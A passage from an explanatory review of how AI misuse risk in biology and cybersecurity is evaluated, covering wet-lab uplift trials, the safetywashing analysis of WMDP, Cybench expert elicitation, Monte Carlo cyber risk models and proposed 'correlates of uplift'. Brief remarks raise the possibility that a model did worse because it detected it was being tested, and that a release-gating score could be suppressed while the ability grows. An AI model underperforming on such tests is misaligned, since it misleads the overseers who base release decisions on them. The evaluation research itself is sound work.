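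Peppin and colleagues recommend studying the whole chain from idea to harm instead of testing only models' knowledge. They pointed out that no study had connected access to information with the later steps. The wet-lab trial has since done so for some of those steps, and its results suggest they were right not to assume the connection.

### How realistic a trial can be

Laboratory trials are better evidence than question scores about whether AI helps people, but they have their own biases. Some of these biases make success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a free laboratory, models with the safety classifiers switched off, and four hours of training in how to use AI.

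Other conditions made AI look less useful than it might be. Participants couldn't take their work home, and they used standard chat services rather than tools built for biology. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, so they were probably less motivated than someone planning an attack. Neither group could email an expert or post a question on a forum. This restriction helped isolate the effect of AI, but a real attacker might combine AI with advice from people, for example by using a model to work out what to ask them.

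Righetti says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world. He thinks they may understate it, because users are still learning and it can take months for others to build tools around a new model. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A developer that relied on the trial alone would make the same kind of mistake as one that relied on a question set.

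### Beginners or experts

Both studies tested beginners, but AI may help trained people more. Someone who has worked in a laboratory can ask a precise question and recognise a bad answer, and may already have the equipment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that even people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners. In the wet-lab trial, participants with more biology experience didn't benefit more from AI in cell culture, but the trial excluded anyone with much experience, so it was unlikely to detect such a difference.

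If trained people benefit from AI before beginners do, a trial with beginners gives a late warning. By the time it shows clear uplift, a graduate student might have had dangerous help for a year or more. Concern about trained people has some precedent, since the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

The case for watching beginners is that there are so many more of them. The expected number of successful attackers in a group is

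number of people × share who would try × chance that each succeeds.

If one in 100,000 of the estimated 30,000 people with the necessary skills and access tried to cause mass harm, there would be 0.3 attackers on average. If AI doubled their chance of success from 20% to 40%, the expected number of successful attacks would rise by 0.06. Among 100 million people with some general education, the same share would give 1,000 attackers, and AI would add as many expected successes by raising each attacker's chance by 0.006 percentage points. All these numbers except the 30,000 are invented, and experts might do more damage per attack, but the example shows that an increase in beginners' success too small for any trial to detect could matter as much as a doubling among experts.

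Experts also have less room to improve at tasks they can already do. AI would probably help them most with unfamiliar steps or new designs, but Righetti points out that that kind of help is much harder to study. Experts are difficult to recruit, there is no agreed measure of success for research nobody has done before, and the work could be hazardous. He wants researchers to start piloting such studies now.

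Existing question sets may better indicate what a trained person could get from a model than what a beginner could, because experts wrote the questions in the terms a trained user would choose. Testing this would require a laboratory trial with trained biologists, and none seems to have been published. Experts differ so much in skill that two small groups might not be comparable, so each participant could do one task with AI and a similar one without it, as the ten beginners did with their written questions. Half would have to start with AI and half without it, because people who have just spent two weeks on one laboratory task will usually be better at the next.

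## Turning scores into estimates of risk

A trial can show how much a model helps people with a task, but a developer deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how likely that help is to lead to harm. To estimate this likelihood, researchers have to combine test results with records of past attacks and expert judgement, then find a way to check the estimate. They also have to ask whether the test measures dangerous capabilities specifically, because it might only measure how good the model is in general.

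### General ability under another name

In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. The title is their word for presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
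2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. This sum is a model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by their score on each safety benchmark, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

If bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is the weight of that benchmark, then

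capability score of model i = Σ wⱼ bᵢⱼ.

This single number captured about 71% of the variation between the models.

For WMDP, the correlations were −0.875 in biology, −0.811 in chemistry and −0.860 in cybersecurity. They are negative only because Ren and colleagues scored every test so that higher meant safer, and a model counts as safer on WMDP if it answers fewer questions correctly. Models that did better on the other tests also tended to answer more WMDP questions correctly. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing.

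For an ordinary model in 2024, a WMDP score added little to what general benchmarks had already shown. WMDP can still measure hazardous knowledge, just as a ruler can measure foot length even though taller people tend to have bigger feet. Ren and colleagues take the result to mean that more capable models are more likely to have knowledge that people could misuse. They also consider WMDP a poor tool for safetywashing, since a developer who builds a more capable model will get a worse safety score.

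The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. This sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and a range that wide makes any two tests of ability correlate. If the models' general ability had varied only a quarter as much, with the same scatter around the trend, the biology correlation would have been about 0.4. Evaluators comparing the leading models of a given year are closer to this narrower range.

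A developer can also deliberately change one of the two abilities much more than the other. Unlearning halved Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP biology but lowered its MMLU score by only one point. A dangerous-capability test is therefore most useful for unusual models, such as one whose developer removed some of its hazardous knowledge or trained it heavily on biology.

A low correlation would not prove that a test is good either, because even a test with a random answer key would have about zero correlation with everything.

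Measures of "general ability" may partly reflect model size. In Ren and colleagues' results, WMDP biology correlated even more strongly with the amount of computing used in training (−0.911) than with the capability score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares two ways of inferring hidden abilities from benchmark scores. Factor models, which social scientists developed to study human intelligence and personality, ignore model size, so the main "ability" they find tends to be a proxy for size. The scaling-law approach used by computer scientists predicts performance from size, but it ignores measurement error and fits too closely to the benchmarks it started from.

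Kearns combines the scaling approach with the factor model, so that a language model's size influences its abilities, and its abilities influence its scores, with some error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, the combined model fitted the data better than the factor model did and predicted scores on new tasks better than the scaling approach did.

Kearns used general reasoning tasks, so the result is only indirectly relevant to dangerous capabilities. But the same analysis could show whether the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests measure a shared ability that model size doesn't explain. Finding one would be much better evidence of construct validity than a developer's description of what its questions cover. The analysis would require scores from many models on all three tests, and Reflection's comparison includes only 13 models.

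### Asking experts what a score means

Even a test that measures a distinct ability doesn't produce a probability of harm. One way to estimate that probability is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining specialists' judgements. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried it with Cybench, the set of 40 hacking exercises.

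They chose one step of one attack, in which a criminal group has already used targeted emails to get into the systems of a large American company and now has to develop and install malware. The experts were to assume that the group could use the AI model without restrictions. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

The experts then went through the same steps for each of five exercises:

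1. They read a description of the exercise and assumed it was the hardest one that a hypothetical model could solve.
2. Each expert privately estimated the chance that the group would succeed with this model's help, and gave a reason.
3. They looked at one another's estimates and discussed them for five minutes. The purpose was to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and they did not have to agree.
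4. Each expert gave a final estimate, and the researchers averaged them.

The experts worked in two separate groups. Their final estimates were:

| Fastest human team's time on the hardest exercise the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

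Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the best models were solving about 93% of the exercises, so the bottom row of the table, which assumes a model that solves them all, is the closest to the present.

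This row also has the widest disagreement. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many messy problems at once, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. More Cybench results can't settle this, because both groups assumed the same performance and disagreed about what it would mean outside the test.

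The agreement within each group means less than it seems to, because only five people gave estimates for the three hardest exercises (three in Group A and two in Group B), and they had just been talking to one another. On the fourth exercise, for example, one member of Group A went from 40% to 55% after the discussion, much closer to the others. If the researchers had divided the same people differently, the groups might have settled on different numbers.

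Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty. They had 15 minutes for each exercise. Several asked how well the company defended itself and how long the criminals had, neither of which the scenario specified.

### Whether this would work with question scores

Murray and colleagues chose Cybench largely because it records how long the fastest human team took on each exercise. These times rank the exercises by difficulty, and a model that solves a slow exercise usually solves the quick ones too. The hardest exercise a model can solve is therefore a fair summary of its ability, and one that an expert can picture.

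A score of 70% on WMDP is much harder to picture, because the expert doesn't know which 70% the model got right and the questions have no natural order. Test-writers could rank the questions by difficulty, either by recording how many specialists answer each one correctly or by using item response theory. The experts could then follow the same procedure, but they would also have to guess whether a model that knows the answers can do the work before judging whether its work would help a criminal. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) considers question sets useful for tracking a model during development, but warns that on their own they may not reflect an attacker's more advanced skills.

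*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters on the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% under several hypothetical AI capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test. Over ten years, those annual risks compound to about 3% and 14%. Comparing the model with a team of virologists partly solves the problem of interpreting percentage scores, because an expert knows roughly what such a team can do.

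But the fivefold increase doesn't isolate the effect of troubleshooting ability. An expert who imagines a model that good at virology will probably also imagine that it is good at planning, coding and explaining things to beginners, so the expert's estimate includes the effect of these more general abilities too.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts had a background in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Nobody can check their estimates directly without observing for many years whether epidemics occur. The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected before the wet-lab trial could be checked against its results, and they were too high both with AI and without it. The forecasters may therefore have misjudged beginners in general as much as they misjudged AI.

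This is a weak reason to suspect that experts' estimates of biological risk are somewhat too high, because the trial was small and one surprising result isn't enough to correct a whole field's judgement.

### A larger calculation for cyber attacks

The Cybench workshop covered one step. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the idea to whole attacks. They calculate

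expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each stage, assuming the previous stage worked. They built nine of these risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each, they first estimated the harm without useful AI, mostly from records of real attacks in the preceding two or three years. They then estimated how each input would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

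Murray and colleagues used no question sets in their risk estimates. They considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because they were multiple choice, which Murray and colleagues regard as unrealistic, or because a language model marked the answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real security flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

Nine experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert gave up to 50 estimates, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of difficulty. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every input from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation) produced a range of possible harm.

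It is important to take all the inputs from one expert at a time, because an expert who is pessimistic about the number of attackers may be pessimistic about the other inputs too. Suppose each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically uncertain by a factor of about four. If they all go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 16.

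Recruiting experts for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the other eight Murray and colleagues had a language model play five invented specialists. They compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

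The AI of October 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. It reduced the estimate in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, for two reasons. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the rare, very large losses that had pulled up the average. The second reason has nothing to do with AI, so the lower estimates do not by themselves show that better tools make governments' hackers less dangerous.

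Some of the human experts also gave odd estimates. One gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The calculation also assumes that defenders don't respond to the new threat. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The model is useful for showing where people disagree. Two experts may both call a system "high risk", one because they expect more attackers and the other because they expect each attack to do more damage, and testing those beliefs requires different evidence.

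### Why the method transfers poorly to biology

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied the same kind of calculation to cyber and biological attacks, hoping to find common thresholds for all AI companies. They reached a rough dollar figure for cyber attacks, but concluded that nobody could yet use this method to set a defensible threshold for biological attacks.

Estimates of risk are harder to check for biological attacks than for cyberattacks because there is little data on real attempts. Criminals attack computers constantly, so researchers can use surveys of victims, reports of break-ins and tests on practice networks to find and correct wrong estimates. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that the number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Researchers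 therefore can't check a biological risk model's predictions against past events. Asking more experts would make the guesses more careful but wouldn't show whether they are right.

Anterola and colleagues call this a difference of kind, which is true of what researchers in each field could eventually learn but overstates how good current cyber estimates are. They start from an estimate of $500 billion of harm from cybercrime a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then divide that total among ten types of attack, and they describe most of the other inputs as their own assumptions. Attackers seldom publish their failures, so even in cybersecurity the chance of success at each stage is partly guesswork.

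Biology also has slightly more data than the argument implies. The wet-lab trial measured how often beginners succeed at several laboratory tasks with harmless materials, and researchers could use those rates for some steps of a larger model. They have no similar data on how many people would try or what would happen after the laboratory work.

The choice of test is another obstacle. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that models haven't saturated, that several organisations have validated, and that covers the whole path to harm. The Virology Capabilities Test meets the first two conditions but covers only one of the six stages into which they divide that path. Because models already outscore the experts on it, the researchers would raise the alarm only if a model both scored high on the test and was shown to help with the later, more physical stages.

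They argue that big improvements in planning and information may matter little while the physical stages remain very difficult. Like the sceptics' argument about practical barriers, this argument is convincing about the absolute risk but not about the relative increase.

Multiplying the chances at each stage can also make the risk look too low, because some stages have more than one route. If the routes are independent and have chances p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one works is

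1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

If a stage can be completed by two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%. An expert who considers only the most obvious route will underestimate the chance of completing the stage by almost half.

### Correlates of uplift

SecureBio has proposed connecting test scores to evidence from people instead of to experts' guesses, an idea it borrows from vaccine research. Once trials have shown that people with more of a certain antibody in their blood fall ill less often, researchers can use a blood test to estimate how well a vaccine protects. They call such markers correlates of protection. SecureBio wants to find "correlates of uplift", test scores that predict how much a model helps people in a laboratory. After a few expensive trials to learn which scores to trust, evaluators could run those tests on every new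 model, including before its release.

This would take several kinds of data. Researchers would have to keep full records of what participants in the trials asked, what the models answered and where the work went wrong. The tests would need questions about the methods used in the trials, so that researchers could compare the two sets of results. For example, if one model helped participants avoid a common mistake and another did not, the first should also do better on questions about that mistake. Researchers would also need to measure the uplift from each of several models, to see whether it rises with their test scores.

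Very little of this last kind of data exists, because the wet-lab trial measured the effect of all its models together. Suppose researchers ran five trials, each with a different model, and found a correlation of 0.9 between test score and uplift. The 95% interval would run from 0.09 to 0.99, which is compatible with almost no relationship. With 20 trials, it would run from 0.76 to 0.96, but the trials would cost $38 million at $1.9 million each. Even this is optimistic, because each trial's estimate of uplift has a wide margin of error.

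Researchers could learn more from each trial by comparing individual mistakes, and the reanalysis of the cloning task described in the previous section begins to do this. A reader commenting on SecureBio's post suggested much the same approach but warned that it requires many assumptions. Someone has to judge whether a newer model would have given better advice, and then whether the participant would have succeeded because of it.

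Anthropic's trials, in which people wrote plans with a model's help, suggest that higher test scores may not always mean more uplift. Anterola and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 at about 35% on the virology test and Opus 4.5 at about 38%, and the uplift measured in the trials also rose, from 1.82 to 1.97 times. Opus 4.6 scored about 42%, but Anthropic judged it slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors. The trials were small and had no margins of error, so the reversal may be chance. Opus 4.6 may also have done worse because it detected that it was being tested.

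Newer models score higher on nearly everything and will probably also help people more, so almost any benchmark would correlate with uplift across generations, even one about school mathematics. To show that a virology test is the right one to watch, researchers would need to compare models with similar general ability but different knowledge of virology. They could create such a difference by filtering a model's training data, as O'Brien's team did, but they would then have to pay for an uplift trial of a model that nobody uses.

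A correlate can also stop predicting risk. SecureBio points out that once a test affects decisions about release, a company could suppress its model's score while the underlying ability keeps growing. The vaccine analogy is weakest here, because antibodies often provide some of the protection themselves, whereas a test score doesn't help anyone in a laboratory. SecureBio also warns about sudden jumps in usefulness. Coding agents spread very quickly once they were good enough for real software work, and a relationship measured before such a jump would not predict it. A correlate found with beginners also might not hold for trained biologists, who need different help.

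Another reader of the post suggests something between a question set and a laboratory trial. Experts would work through a realistic scenario, some with a model and some without, and write a protocol, which a trusted practitioner could try out in a laboratory. This would include the interaction between person and model that question sets leave out, and only the practitioner would need a laboratory. If it is cheap enough to repeat for each new model, it could also supply the separate estimates of uplift that SecureBio's proposal needs.
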